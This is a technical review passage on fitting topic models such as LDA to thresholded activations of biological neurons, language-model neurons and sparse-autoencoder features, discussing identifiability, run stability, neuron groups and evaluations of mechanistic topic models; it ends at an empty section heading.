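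Later work widened the range of events and documents. Hathway (2020), in *Biologically-inspired machine learning approaches to large-scale neural data analysis*, added further features of each neuron's firing and suggested including other signals, such as local field potentials, which reflect the combined electrical activity of many cells. *Obliviate! Reviewing Neural Fundamentals of Intentional Forgetting from a Meta-Analytic Perspective* treats each brain-imaging study as a document and the small volumes of brain active in it, rather than neurons, as words.

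*Hippocampal adult-born granule cells drive network activity in a mouse model* (Sparks, Liao and colleagues, 2020) used a model that reduces to LDA to analyse data from five mice with epilepsy. Each document was a brief abnormal discharge between seizures, and its events were the cells that the discharge activated. A cell counted as activated if its response exceeded the 95th percentile of its own responses at 10,000 random moments. A cell whose activity was unrelated to the discharges would therefore still count as activated in about 5% of them.

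The model had no information about cell type, but some of its topics consisted mainly of cells born in adulthood. Sparks and colleagues called a topic dominated by these cells if it contained more of them than 95% of random groups of the same size. By chance, at most about 5% of topics should meet this criterion, but about 25% did, whatever number of topics they chose. In mice without epilepsy, where the documents were a normal kind of burst called a sharp-wave ripple, all the topics mixed the two cell types. The comparison with random groups is stronger evidence of real structure than a topic's appearance. It does not show that the adult-born cells cause the discharges, although the paper's title suggests that they do, and Sparks and colleagues concede that the discharges may differ because they start in different places.

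### Why runs disagree

The same topic may be numbered 3 in one run and 17 in another, because the numbering is arbitrary. Its probabilities also vary slightly between runs, because Gibbs sampling draws assignments at random.

Local optima cause more serious differences. Suppose a layer has neurons for law, sport and cooking, and K = 3. From a random start, topic 1 may absorb both law and sport while topics 2 and 3 split cooking between them. To correct this, the sampler must move the sport events out of topic 1 one at a time. The first moves are improbable because both factors of the sampling formula are larger for a topic that already has many events from the same document and of the same type. A run can stay in this state for a long time, while a run with another seed finds the three subjects immediately. In a review of topic stability, Hosseiny Marani and Baumer attribute the differences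 between runs to such local optima and random starts.

The number of topics can have a similar effect. With K = 2, two of the three subjects must merge, and with K = 4, one of them may split. Different seeds may merge or split different subjects. Sparks and colleagues used this reasoning to choose six topics. They fitted the model ten times for each number of topics in each mouse and found that the activity of different topics became more correlated as the number grew, reaching 0.5 at fifteen topics. They interpreted this as true groups being split. But two distinct groups can also be active together, so the correlation alone does not identify the right number.

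There may be no right number of topics, K, for a language model. A law topic can split into criminal and commercial law, and these can split further, without any level being the true one. Reporting which groups of neurons persist across a range of K is more informative than defending a single value.

### Different topics that fit equally well

Even with unlimited computing time and the correct K, the data may not determine the topics. Statisticians call such a model non-identifiable. *Learning Topic Models* (2021) notes that a topic model without further constraints is almost always non-identifiable.

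For example, a vocabulary of four events might have two true topics, A and B. Blending them gives a second pair, A′ and B′, where A′ is 80% A and 20% B, and B′ is the reverse.

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Event 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Topic B | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Topic A′ | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Topic B′ | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Document with 70% A and 30% B | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

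The last row is also what A′ and B′ give in shares of 83.3% and 16.7%. In general, if a document's share of A is t, its share of A′ is

s = (t − 0.2)/0.6

This is a possible share whenever t is between 0.2 and 0.8. If no document has more than 80% of either true topic, both pairs give every document exactly the same event probabilities, so only the prior can distinguish them, however many documents there are. Yet the pairs lead to different conclusions, because events 1 and 3 never come from the same topic under the first pair but always can under the second.

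The priors break the tie, but not necessarily in favour of the true topics. With α = 1, the prior makes every share between 0 and 100% equally probable. If the topics were A and B, about a fifth of the documents should have more than 80% of A, and about a fifth less than 20%, but none do. With A′ and B′, the prior does not predict these missing documents. Each long document therefore favours A′ and B′ by a factor of about 1/0.6, or 1.67, and ten favour them by a factor of about 165. A small η favours A and B, but η applies once per topic and α once per document. In a large collection, α can therefore outweigh η, and every seed might return the same wrong pair, A′ and B′.

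This could plausibly happen with neurons. If every passage gets at least 20% of its events from neurons that respond to punctuation and grammar, no passage's events come only from the legal topic. LDA could then mix the grammar neurons into the legal topic and every other topic without fitting the counts any worse.

One remedy is to look for events that belong to only one topic. *Recent Advances in Text Analysis* (2024) defines an anchor word as one whose occurrence almost always indicates a particular topic, such as "gunshot" for crime or "Nasdaq" for finance. If every topic has an anchor word and a further technical condition holds, the model is identifiable. In the example, all four events are anchors for A or B, while A′ and B′ have none, so only the true pair satisfies the assumption.

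Polysemantic neurons make poor anchors. *Anchor-Free Correlated Topic Modeling* (2016) shows that a weaker condition, called sufficiently scattered, is enough for one way of fitting topics and does not need anchors. According to *Learning Hidden Markov Models from Pairwise Co-occurrences with Application to Topic Modeling* (2018), this condition still requires each topic to have at least K − 1 events with zero probability, though having them is not sufficient. With 50 topics, each topic needs only 49 such events in a layer of 14,336 neurons. But a percentile threshold on a smooth neuron produces some events in almost every kind of text, so the zeros may not exist.

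The documents can supply the missing information instead. A document with 90% of A would have only 10% of its events in the last two columns of the table, whereas A′ and B′ require at least 20%. The document must be long enough to show this difference. If the true rate were 20%, a document of 20 events would have two or fewer in those columns about 21% of the time, but a document of 100 events would have ten or fewer only about 0.6% of the time. Shorter passages are more likely to consist almost entirely of one topic, but they provide fewer events.

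*Minimum Volume Topic Modeling* (2019) relies on a similar idea. It chooses the topics that enclose the documents as tightly as possible. This recovers the true topics if enough documents lack at least one topic entirely. With only two topics, those documents must be pure. If no document is more than 80% one topic, the method chooses A′ and B′, which are wrong. Researchers can run a language model on texts chosen to be nearly pure, such as plain lists of legal citations, which gives them more control over its activity than they would have over a mouse's brain.

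### Checking whether topics are stable and correct

To compare two runs, a researcher first pairs each topic in one with its closest counterpart in the other. The result depends on the measure of similarity. Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Repeatability is not recovery*, used three:

- Jaccard similarity is the number of top events that two topics share, divided by the number of different events in the two lists together. Two lists of ten with eight events in common score 8/12, or 0.67.
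- Rank-biased overlap also compares lists, but gives more weight to agreement near the top.
- Jensen–Shannon similarity compares all the probabilities and is 1 when they are identical.

Topics A and A′ have the same top two events in the same order, so the Jaccard similarity of their top-two lists is 1, but their Jensen–Shannon similarity is only 0.67. Lists of top neurons can therefore match perfectly across runs even when the rest of the topic differs.

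*Measuring LDA Topic Stability from Clusters of Replicated Runs* (2018) uses a similar procedure to Hathway and Goodman's. It fits 20 topics 20 times to 270,000 descriptions of Firefox code changes, sorts the 400 resulting topics into 20 clusters and gives each cluster a stability score. A score for each topic is more useful than one for the whole model, since some topics may recur in every run while others appear in only a few. Fits to shuffled counts provide a baseline for any of these measures, because neurons that fire often will appear in many lists by chance.

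Researchers can also check the topics by calculating held-out likelihood. They fit the topics to some of the documents, estimate a new document's topic shares from half of its events, and calculate how probable the other half is under the model. Runs stuck in a poor local optimum should score lower, as should models with so many topics that they fit noise in the training documents. The new documents should come from different texts, since neighbouring passages share context. This check cannot distinguish A and B from A′ and B′ unless some of the new documents are purer than the training documents, because otherwise both pairs give the same probabilities.

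Agreement between runs can overstate how well LDA has recovered the true topics. Magsarjav and colleagues generated 50 collections of documents from LDA's own generative model, with ten known topics, and fitted LDA 50 times to each collection. The fitted topics were generally more similar to one another than to the true topics. The conditions were favourable in one respect, because most documents came almost entirely from one topic. With ten topics and α at 0.01, two events from the same document would come from the same topic about 92% of the time. The gap probably arises partly because all 50 fits to a collection used the same finite sample, so its chance patterns could affect them all in similar ways.

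Stability was somewhat better as a guide to the number of topics. Magsarjav and colleagues tried values of K from 5 to 20, and their measures generally gave a signal near the true value of ten, though its strength depended on the kind of topics and on the measure. A standard score for the coherence of top words gave a similar result when the topics were clearly separated, but generally gave too low a number when they overlapped. One would expect polysemantic neurons to produce overlapping topics.

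A topic can also describe the collection accurately and still mislead about the network. Suppose every court judgment in a collection begins with a date. Neurons that respond to dates and neurons that respond to legal terms will be active in the same documents, and the model may group them into one topic with every seed. The topic will also fit held-out judgments from the same source. It would split in a collection where letters and news reports also begin with dates.

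Changing the seed varies only the fitting, so the 100 runs on one mouse's recording could not show whether the topics depended on the squares the mouse was shown. Refitting on a random half of the documents also varies the sample, but the documents still come from the same source. Separating the date neurons from the legal ones requires a collection from a different source, with the same neurons and thresholds. Sparks and colleagues came closer to this by fitting a separate model to each of their five mice, but the mice had different cells, so there was no obvious way to match topics between them. In a language model, neuron 12 is the same unit in every text, so topics from different collections are straightforward to compare.

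## Raw neurons as the vocabulary

Two arXiv searches for topic models over a language model's neurons found no study that fits LDA to thresholded activations, but they could easily have missed one. The closest method they found is matrix factorisation, a relative of LDA, which *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) applies to activations without thresholding them.

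Researchers who look for language-specific neurons threshold activations and count how often each neuron fires in each labelled language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) counts a neuron as firing if its activation is above zero. If a neuron fires on 30% of French tokens, 10% of German tokens and no tokens in other languages, normalising these rates across languages gives 75% for French and 25% for German.

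An LDA topic gives each neuron's share of the topic's counts, whereas the first method gives each language's share of a neuron's counts. A neuron that fires rarely, and only on French, would therefore score as perfectly French by the first method but have a tiny probability in a French topic.

### Why neurons reflect the surrounding text

Counting how often neurons fire over a passage is useful only if they respond to more than the current token. Information about the rest of the passage has to reach them through attention. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) explains how this happens in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters.

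Attention in that layer consists of several heads, each of which computes a weighted average over the current and earlier tokens. Gibson selected six heads that spread their attention widely and whose weights depend little on which words are present. If the position and the current token stay fixed, these heads' combined contribution to the input of neuron j is roughly

p₁c(x₁) + p₂c(x₂) + … + pₙc(xₙ)

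Here p₁ is the weight of the first position, x₁ is the token there, and c(x₁) is a number that depends on the token and on neuron j. The neuron's input is therefore roughly a weighted count of the words so far, similar to the information LDA uses on text.

Gibson calculated these numbers from the model's weights and a single sample text. For one neuron, "favour", "Labour" and "centre" have some of the largest positive contributions, and "favor", "color" and "center" some of the largest negative ones. The neuron activates on Commonwealth English and not on American English. Other neurons respond to astronomy, religion or computer code. Across the context-sensitive neurons, the median correlation between the estimated and true contributions was about 0.95 on 1,000 web texts. The estimate was worse for texts, such as the Bible, with an unusual proportion of common function words. The analysis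 covers only the first layer, and Gibson found it harder to extend to models that, like Pythia, encode position by rotating vectors.

These results make neurons plausible words for a topic model, but they also suggest that LDA could return much the same topics from the neurons as from the text. If several neurons each receive a weighted count of words, they may fire together only because the words occur together. Fitting a second topic model to the words of the same passages would show how much the neurons add.

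The choice of layer probably matters too. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that respond to whole contexts mostly in the middle layers of Pythia models. One of them fires on the word "return" only in Go code. In the early layers, many neurons combine to recognise short sequences of tokens. Topics fitted over long passages should therefore be easier to interpret in the middle layers, and the early layers would need much shorter documents.

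### A neuron that fires for French and for code

LDA is attractive for polysemantic neurons mainly because it lets an event belong to several topics. For example, in a vocabulary of three neurons, neuron A might fire only on French, neuron B only on code, and neuron C on both.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| French topic | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Code topic | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

In a passage that is 95% French topic and 5% code topic, the probability that a firing of C came from the French topic is

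0.95 × 0.2 / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.3) ≈ 93%

In a passage that is 90% code topic, a firing of C has about a 93% probability of having come from the code topic. LDA estimates the topic shares from all the firings in the passage, and the firings of A and B are the most informative because each neuron belongs to only one topic. A researcher can therefore use the neurons that fire with C to interpret its firings.

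A programming tutorial written in French is harder to model with LDA. If half of its events come from each topic, every firing of C has a 40% probability of coming from the French topic, whether it occurred on a word of prose or on a bracket, because LDA ignores position. Separating the firings on prose from those on code would require shorter documents.

Superposition causes a different problem, because some features lower a neuron's activation. Gurnee and colleagues report that many neurons for code do not fire inside code comments. Suppose neuron C's input is the sum of +3 if the text is French, +3 if it is code, −3 if it is a comment, and a constant −1. The activation equals this sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, and any activation above 1 counts as an event.

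| Text at the token | French | Code | Comment | Constant | Activation | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French prose | 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 | Yes |
| Ordinary code | 0 | 3 | 0 | −1 | 2 | Yes |
| English comment in code | 0 | 3 | −3 | −1 | 0 | No |
| French comment in code | 3 | 3 | −3 | −1 | 2 | Yes |
| French phrase quoted in code | 3 | 3 | 0 | −1 | 5 | Yes |

In the English comment, the contribution from the comment cancels the one from code, so neither appears in the counts. In the French comment, the neuron fires only because French and code both contribute. If either were missing, the sum would be −1. Yet LDA assigns each event to one topic. It may give French and code a 50% probability each, but this means that one of them produced the event and it is unclear which, not that they produced it together.

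LDA can still fit the counts, which are never negative, because the cancellation happens before events are counted. It could use one topic for ordinary code, where C fires often, and another for comments in code, where C fires rarely. Both topics would describe real kinds of text, but neither would correspond to the code feature or the comment feature. Such a solution also becomes unwieldy as the number of features grows, since twenty features that can each be present or absent have more than a million combinations.

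LDA should therefore be good at distinguishing the contexts in which a neuron like C fires, as long as most documents contain only one of those contexts. It is poorly suited to recovering features that add or cancel at a single token.

Neurons that fire together can also represent separate properties. Gurnee and colleagues found individual neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive. They suggest that a model would probably represent "living female soccer player" with three neurons, one for each property. Biographies of such players could lead LDA to merge the three neurons into one topic, and dated court judgments could lead it to merge neurons for dates and legal terms.

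### Topic models as matrix factorisation

Because LDA averages the topics' event probabilities according to their shares in a document, the whole table of expected counts is a product of two smaller tables, one of topic shares and one of topics. With 100 events per document, the French and code topics give these counts:

| Document | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| French page, all French topic | 80 | 0 | 20 |
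| Code page, all code topic | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| French tutorial, half of each | 40 | 35 | 25 |

Non-negative matrix factorisation starts from a table like this and searches for the two smaller ones. If one drops LDA's priors and estimates the topic shares directly, maximising the likelihood of the counts is equivalent to a factorisation that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of error. Factorisation more often minimises squared error, which works for activations of any size and so doesn't require a threshold.

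When Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi wrote *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), they found no research that used matrix factorisation on language-processing networks, only a 2020 blog post by Alammar. They call the method local because it factorises the activations from one sentence at a time. A group of neurons found in one sentence may not recur in the next, whereas LDA fits its topics to a whole collection.

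Their survey also explains why an automatic way to find groups of neurons would be useful. Matching neurons to a concept one at a time misses neurons that represent it only in combination. Ablation can test a group, but finding the best group that way would require trying every combination. Clustering neurons whose activations correlate takes much less computation. Sajjad and colleagues cite an earlier study that used this method and classified 85% of the neurons in pretrained models as redundant. They count any single output of any component as a neuron, so the figure may not hold for feed-forward neurons. If it roughly does, a long topic could consist largely of neurons that repeat the same information.

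### Compositional neuron groups

Shafran and colleagues factorise the activations of one feed-forward layer over a large text. Their table A has a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and they approximate it as

A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a feature, which gives every neuron a positive or negative weight. Each column of Y gives the strength of every feature at one token. This is called semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation because only Y has to be non-negative. It suits most current models, whose neurons can have negative activations.

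The fitting starts from random tables and alternates between updating Z and updating Y to reduce the squared error. To keep features small, it sets all but the largest weights by absolute value in each column of Z to zero. As in LDA, the researcher chooses the number of features in advance.

Negative weights allow the factorisation to represent the cancellation that LDA misses. Let neuron C have a weight of 2 in a French feature, 2 in a code feature and −2 in a comment feature, and let each feature have strength 1 wherever it is present. The sums for the first four rows of the earlier table are then 2, 2, 0 and 2, which match the activations. For the French phrase quoted in code, the sum is 4 but the activation is 5, because the neuron's activation is not a simple sum of its inputs. The factorisation still represents French and code as contributing to the same activation.

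Keeping the sign and size of each weight also makes it possible to calculate the direction that a feature adds to the token's running total, by multiplying the feature's neuron weights by the layer's output weights. If two neurons fire together but push the output in opposite directions, their effects largely cancel in this calculation. An LDA topic would list both neurons as highly probable, and its probabilities alone would not show that their effects cancel.

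**Detecting concepts.** Shafran and colleagues fitted between 100 and 400 features to layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. For each feature, they had GPT-4o-mini describe the inputs on which it was strongest. They then generated five sentences that matched the description and five neutral ones, and measured how closely the activations in each sentence resembled the feature. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two groups' average similarities, so averages of 0.4 for the matching sentences and 0.2 for the neutral ones give 0.69.

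More than three quarters of the features scored above zero, but even a feature that barely separates the two kinds of sentence does that. The comparison with SAEs is more informative. The features scored about as well as those of large public SAEs, and better than those of SAEs with the same number of features trained on the same data.

**Steering.** To test whether the features also affect what Llama and Gemma write, Shafran and colleagues amplified each feature while the model continued the phrase "I think that". They generated eight continuations at each of seven strengths in each direction, or 112 per feature. GPT-4o-mini rated how well the continuations expressed the concept and how fluent they were, each from 0 to 2. The combined score is the harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower of the two scores than an ordinary average is. For example, a concept score of 2 and a fluency score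 of 0.5 give 0.8 instead of 1.25.

The factorised features outperformed both kinds of SAE at every layer tested. They often matched or exceeded a supervised method that subtracts average activations on 72 neutral sentences from those on 72 sentences about the concept. These results are stronger evidence for neuron groups than a list of plausible labels would be, but the comparison has two limitations. First, it used only 100 randomly chosen features from each public SAE, and a random feature from a large dictionary may represent something too narrow to come up after "I think that". Second, in later layers, each feature's description came from the tokens whose scores it raises or lowers most, so the steering test partly measured the same effect again, although this applied to every method. GPT-4o-mini's ratings agreed well with human ones on 50 examples, with a rank correlation of 0.8.

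**Days of the week.** Groups can share neurons. In GPT-2 Large, the features for the seven days of the week had a core of neurons in common, and each day also had neurons of its own. Shafran and colleagues amplified each group separately and measured the change in the model's logits for the names of the days.

| Neurons amplified | Change for that day | Change for the other six days |
|---|---|---|
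| Monday only | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday only | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Wednesday only | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Thursday only | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Friday only | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday only | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Sunday only | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |

Amplifying the core raised all seven days' scores by 4.7 to 6.0. A rise of 5.8 multiplies a token's odds relative to an unaffected token by about 330. Amplifying the neurons specific to one day raised that day's score and lowered the other days' scores in 40 of 42 cases. The exceptions were Wednesday's score when the Thursday neurons were amplified and Sunday's score when the Saturday neurons were amplified.

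LDA could place the core neurons in seven weekday topics, just as it places the word "bank" in two, but only if it had documents in which the days occur separately. A timetable mentions all of them, so counts over whole timetables would favour a single weekday topic. LDA also cannot express that the Tuesday neurons lower the score for Monday, because its probabilities describe only when neurons fire.

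When Shafran and colleagues repeatedly factorised the features of GPT-2 Small into progressively smaller sets, the features became broader. Features for single days merged into ones for parts of the week, and then into a general one for days. As with the number of topics in LDA, there may be no single correct number of features. They tested at most a few hundred features, so it is unclear how well the method would separate the many thousands that a modern layer may represent.

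*Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* reports overlapping groups on a much larger scale. Its sets for subjects and for recurring patterns each contain between 40,000 and 53,000 neurons, about 4% of the feed-forward neurons in Qwen3.8-27B. Fixing the ecology set at zero made the model describe a passage about a collapsing ecosystem as biophysics, but it still recognised the pattern of a critical threshold. Silencing at least as many random neurons did not change its answers. This is evidence that large overlapping groups of neurons can affect how a model identifies a subject. However, the paper does not describe how the neurons were selected, so it does not show that a topic model would find the same groups.

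### Reading topics of words from the weights

Lim and Lauw (2023), in *Disentangling Transformer Language Models as Superposed Topic Models*, had earlier connected neurons with topics in the opposite way. They looked for several topics within one neuron, and their topics consist of ordinary words. Their main procedure doesn't run the model on a corpus:

1. From the model's weights, calculate how much the neuron raises or lowers the score of each token in the vocabulary. The simplest version multiplies the neuron's output weights by the matrix that produces the final token scores.
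2. Take the tokens at the top and bottom of the resulting list, match them to words, and link words that tend to occur together in Wikipedia.
3. Split the linked words into smaller sets, and choose from each set the ten words that fit together best.

They measure how well two words fit together by normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = log(P(both) / (P(first) × P(second))) / −log P(both)

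If two words each appear in 1% of text windows and appear together in 0.5%, the value is 0.74. It would be zero if they occurred independently. A topic's score is the average over all pairs of its ten words.

Choosing the best ten words from a pool of hundreds will often produce a convincing topic by chance. Lim and Lauw therefore applied the same procedure to 50,000 random pools. The results for GPT-2's feed-forward neurons, using the simplest calculation, were as follows:

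| Source of words | Topics per pool | Average score of best topic | Average score of all topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, raised tokens | 9.76 | 0.218 | 0.119 |
| GPT-2 Small, lowered tokens | 2.19 | 0.166 | 0.132 |
| GPT-2 XL, raised tokens | 9.12 | 0.199 | 0.117 |
| GPT-2 XL, lowered tokens | 3.78 | 0.160 | 0.118 |
| Random tokens | 5.77 | 0.145 | 0.064 |

The tokens that neurons raise clearly contain more coherent groups than random tokens do. The tokens they lower contain fewer, and about a third of those pools in GPT-2 Small produced no topic. One neuron in that model had a finance topic with "wholesale", "price" and "demand", which scored 0.197, and a visual topic with "pale", "black" and "white", which scored 0.187. Its third topic, with "sit", "hall" and "corner", scored 0.106. That is above the average for all random topics but below the average for the best topic in a random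 pool, so the third topic could easily be a product of the selection.

Lim and Lauw also tried linking these topics to a chosen corpus. They let each token vote for highly active units in each layer and kept the topics of units with enough votes. This resembles counting events, but the votes do not record which units were active in the same document. The topics therefore still come from the weights and word statistics.

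For neuron C, their method could reveal French words and programming terms as separate groups without any French or code documents. But the method would show which tokens the neuron makes more likely, while LDA would show the contexts in which the neuron fires, and these can differ. The method also uses Wikipedia to determine which words belong together, so if a neuron raises the scores of words that rarely appear together there, it will miss the group, however important the group is to the language model.

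## Sparse-autoencoder features as the vocabulary

Zheng and colleagues fit LDA to a language model's activations, using events from SAE features instead of neurons, and call the result a mechanistic topic model. In a model fitted to summaries of bills from the US Congress, one topic gives high probability to features for immigration status, government regulation and labour conditions. Every feature already has a short description written by a language model, so a researcher can read a topic without first finding out what each feature responds to.

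### From text to counts

Zheng and colleagues use Gemma 2 9B, an open language model with nine billion parameters, and an SAE with 16,384 features at layer 10. The SAE comes from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained on every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and on some layers of the 27B model.

These SAEs replace ReLU with JumpReLU, which has a learned threshold for each feature. It leaves values above the threshold unchanged and sets all others to zero. If a feature's threshold is 1.0, a value of 0.6 becomes zero, whereas ReLU would keep it. The SAE therefore discards the weakest activations before Zheng and colleagues apply their own rule, which counts only values above the 80th percentile of the feature's non-zero activations.

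Each token produces few events. According to Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features with their descriptions, an SAE of the same size at layer 33 has 114 active features per token on average. Keeping the strongest fifth would leave about 23 events, compared with about 1,800 in the earlier example of a layer with SiLU neurons.

The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Run each document through the first ten layers of Gemma and then through the SAE.
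2. For each feature, count the tokens at which it exceeds its threshold.
3. Delete features that are too common or whose descriptions suggest that they are irrelevant.
4. Fit the topic model to the remaining counts.
5. Take the 12 most probable features of each topic, and have a language model remove up to two that seem out of place.

The first step doesn't need Gemma's later layers, which saves time. On one Nvidia H200 processor, it processes 735 short online comments or 7.6 Wikipedia articles per second.

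### The equations of mechanistic LDA

Let f_i(t) be the strength of feature i at token t, and let τ_i be its threshold. The count for feature i in document d is

c_di = number of tokens t in d with f_i(t) > τ_i

The rest is ordinary LDA. Each topic k has a list of feature probabilities β_k, and each document has a list of topic shares θ_d:

β_k ~ Dirichlet(η)

θ_d ~ Dirichlet(α)

c_d ~ Multinomial(N_d, π_d)

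Here c_d is the document's list of counts, N_d is its total number of events, and π_d is its list of feature probabilities, with one entry for each feature:

π_di = θ_d1 β_1i + θ_d2 β_2i + … + θ_dK β_Ki

For example, suppose there are three features and two topics:

| | Immigration feature | Regulation feature | Tax feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration topic | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Tax topic | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
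| Bill with 80% immigration topic | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Bill with 20% immigration topic | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

If 21 of a bill's 50 events come from the immigration feature, 19 from the regulation feature and 10 from the tax feature, these counts are about 150,000 times more probable with an 80% share of the immigration topic than with a 20% share. LDA is overconfident here because it treats each firing as separate evidence, even though a feature often fires on several neighbouring tokens for the same reason.

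Zheng and colleagues fit 100 topics to most collections and 50 to a small collection of poems. The automatic search tries 25 combinations of settings for each model and collection, with α between 0.01 and 5 and η between 0.01 and 0.1.

### Topics as vectors and clusters

A second version adapts the embedded topic model (ETM), which represents words and topics as vectors in the same space. A word is probable under a topic if their vectors point in similar directions. SAE features already have directions in Gemma's activation space, so in the mechanistic ETM a topic is also a vector in that space. Features with similar directions tend to have similar probabilities under a topic, even if they rarely occur in the same documents. LDA doesn't use directions, so it would have to learn any such similarity from the counts. The mechanistic ETM also replaces the multinomial distribution with the binomial.

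The third version adapts BERTopic, which clusters whole documents. It represents each document by its features, compresses that representation to a few dimensions and finds dense groups of documents. Each group becomes a topic, and the features that are common in that group but rarer in others receive the largest weights. This version groups the documents before describing each group, whereas LDA estimates both at once.

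### The pairwise judge

Word topics and feature topics are hard to compare with standard scores, because the scores depend on how often vocabulary items occur. Zheng and colleagues instead use a test they call topic judge, which asks a language model which of two sets of topics better describes a document.

Each comparison uses a randomly chosen document and its one or two largest topics from each of two models. GPT-4.1 reads the document and both sets of topics, then chooses one set or declares a tie. It is instructed to consider subject matter, emotion and style. In half of the test, it sees the topics' top words or feature descriptions. In the other half, it sees a one-sentence summary of each topic, also written by GPT-4.1.

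The choices become scores through the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each topic model m a strength s_m and assumes that

P(m beats m′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_m − s_m′)))

Zheng and colleagues convert the strengths to Elo ratings with an average of 1500. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

One document in the test is Walt Whitman's poem about a live oak that grows alone in Louisiana. The top words were "tree", "plants" and "leaves" in one word topic, and "spring", "summer" and "autumn" in another. The feature topics included companionship, longing and autumn leaves, but also farming and humour. GPT-4.1 chose the feature topics, and its explanation described companionship and solitude as central to the poem but some of the features as irrelevant.

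The test covers eight collections: newsgroup posts, congressional bills, Wikipedia articles, Yelp reviews, news stories, online comments that express emotion, poems, and fiction written in response to prompts. Each collection has two formats, giving 16 sets of scores, and a mechanistic model had the best score in 14 of them. Each of the three mechanistic models also has a word-based counterpart, and the mechanistic model scored higher in 42 of the 48 direct comparisons.

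The congressional bills were an exception. In an earlier version of the paper, LDA on words scored 1757 for the bills and LDA on features scored 1604, so GPT-4.1 would choose the word topics about 71% of the time. Zheng and colleagues explain that exact keywords described the bills more specifically than general feature descriptions. When GPT-4.1 saw summaries of the same topics instead, the scores were 1599 and 1600, so the format in which topics are presented can change the result.

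### The human check

A test with 68 participants suggests that format matters to people too. The participants ranked sets of topics for Wikipedia articles and poems, and Zheng and colleagues converted the rankings to Elo scores:

| Model | Wikipedia, top items | Wikipedia, summaries | Poems, top items | Poems, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA on words | 1529 | 1574 | 1525 | 1546 |
| LDA on features | 1657 | 1574 | 1619 | 1550 |
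| ETM on words | 1550 | 1492 | 1471 | 1401 |
| ETM on features | 1654 | 1585 | 1627 | 1561 |
| BERTopic on words | 1338 | 1355 | 1487 | 1592 |
| BERTopic on features | 1502 | 1430 | 1519 | 1550 |

The feature versions scored higher in ten of the twelve comparisons, tied in one and lost in one, which supports GPT-4.1's general preference for them. But for LDA, the advantage of 128 points on Wikipedia and 94 on poems almost disappeared when people read summaries. Much of that advantage may have arisen because a phrase is easier to understand than a list of single words. Summaries could also hide a real difference by making every topic sound equally fluent. The ETM results are less ambiguous, because the version with features led by at least 93 points in both formats.

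### Coherence, diversity and stability

A topic can describe a document well even if some of its features have little to do with one another. To measure coherence separately, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate how closely the top ten items of each topic were related, from 1 to 3. They also ran an intrusion test, in which GPT-4.1 had to pick out the one item that came from a different topic than the other five. Guessing would succeed about 17% of the time.

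The earlier version of the paper gives these averages for LDA on five of the collections:

| Collection | Rating, words | Rating, features | Intruder found, words | Intruder found, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | 2.65 | 2.55 | 75% | 79% |
| Congressional bills | 2.96 | 2.82 | 71% | 73% |
| Wikipedia articles | 2.83 | 2.72 | 77% | 78% |
| Emotional comments | 2.18 | 2.82 | 53% | 83% |
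| Poems | 2.30 | 2.61 | 55% | 73% |

On the first three collections, the word topics received higher ratings, while the feature topics did slightly better on the intrusion test. Other word models did better still. BERTopic on words had a rating of 2.97 and an intrusion score of 86% on Wikipedia, compared with 2.67 and 79% for BERTopic on features. Features produced their large gains on the comments and poems. A short comment contains few words, and two comments can express surprise without sharing any words, but the same feature may fire on both.

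The latest version reports that the mechanistic models match or exceed the others on coherence overall. These scores partly reflect how the lists were prepared, because a language model removes up to two items that seem out of place before GPT-4.1 rates each topic. Word topics go through the same step, so it doesn't directly favour features, but it makes both kinds of topic look more coherent than the fitted probabilities alone would. Feature descriptions may also make intruders easier to find because they repeat one another. For example, one topic includes both "references to combat and military actions" and "topics related to military actions and warfare", so almost any other description would stand out.

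Topic diversity is the number of different items in the topics' top-25 lists, divided by the total length of the lists. For LDA in the latest version, it was 0.83 with features and 0.54 with words on the emotional comments, but 0.53 with features and 0.75 with words on Yelp reviews. With 100 topics, a diversity of 0.53 means that the 2,500 list entries contain 1,325 different features.

Topics can also be checked against the documents' labels, without using a language model to judge them. If each document is assigned to its largest topic, purity is the share of documents that have their topic's most common label. On the emotional comments, which have 28 labels, purity was 31% for LDA on features and 28% for LDA on words, a much smaller advantage than the coherence scores suggest. On the newsgroup posts, LDA on words did better, with 54% compared with 49% for LDA on features.

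Mechanistic LDA was more stable across random seeds than LDA on words. Zheng and colleagues trained each model five times, matched the topics between runs and measured how much their top features or words differed, with 0 for identical rankings. On the five more conventional collections, the average distance was 0.29 with features and 0.45 with words. When they compared the topics' top documents instead, the distances were 0.48 with features and 0.74 with words. All five runs used the same SAE to turn Gemma's activations into features. Training another SAE could produce a different dictionary, and these figures don't include that variation.

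### What the filter removes

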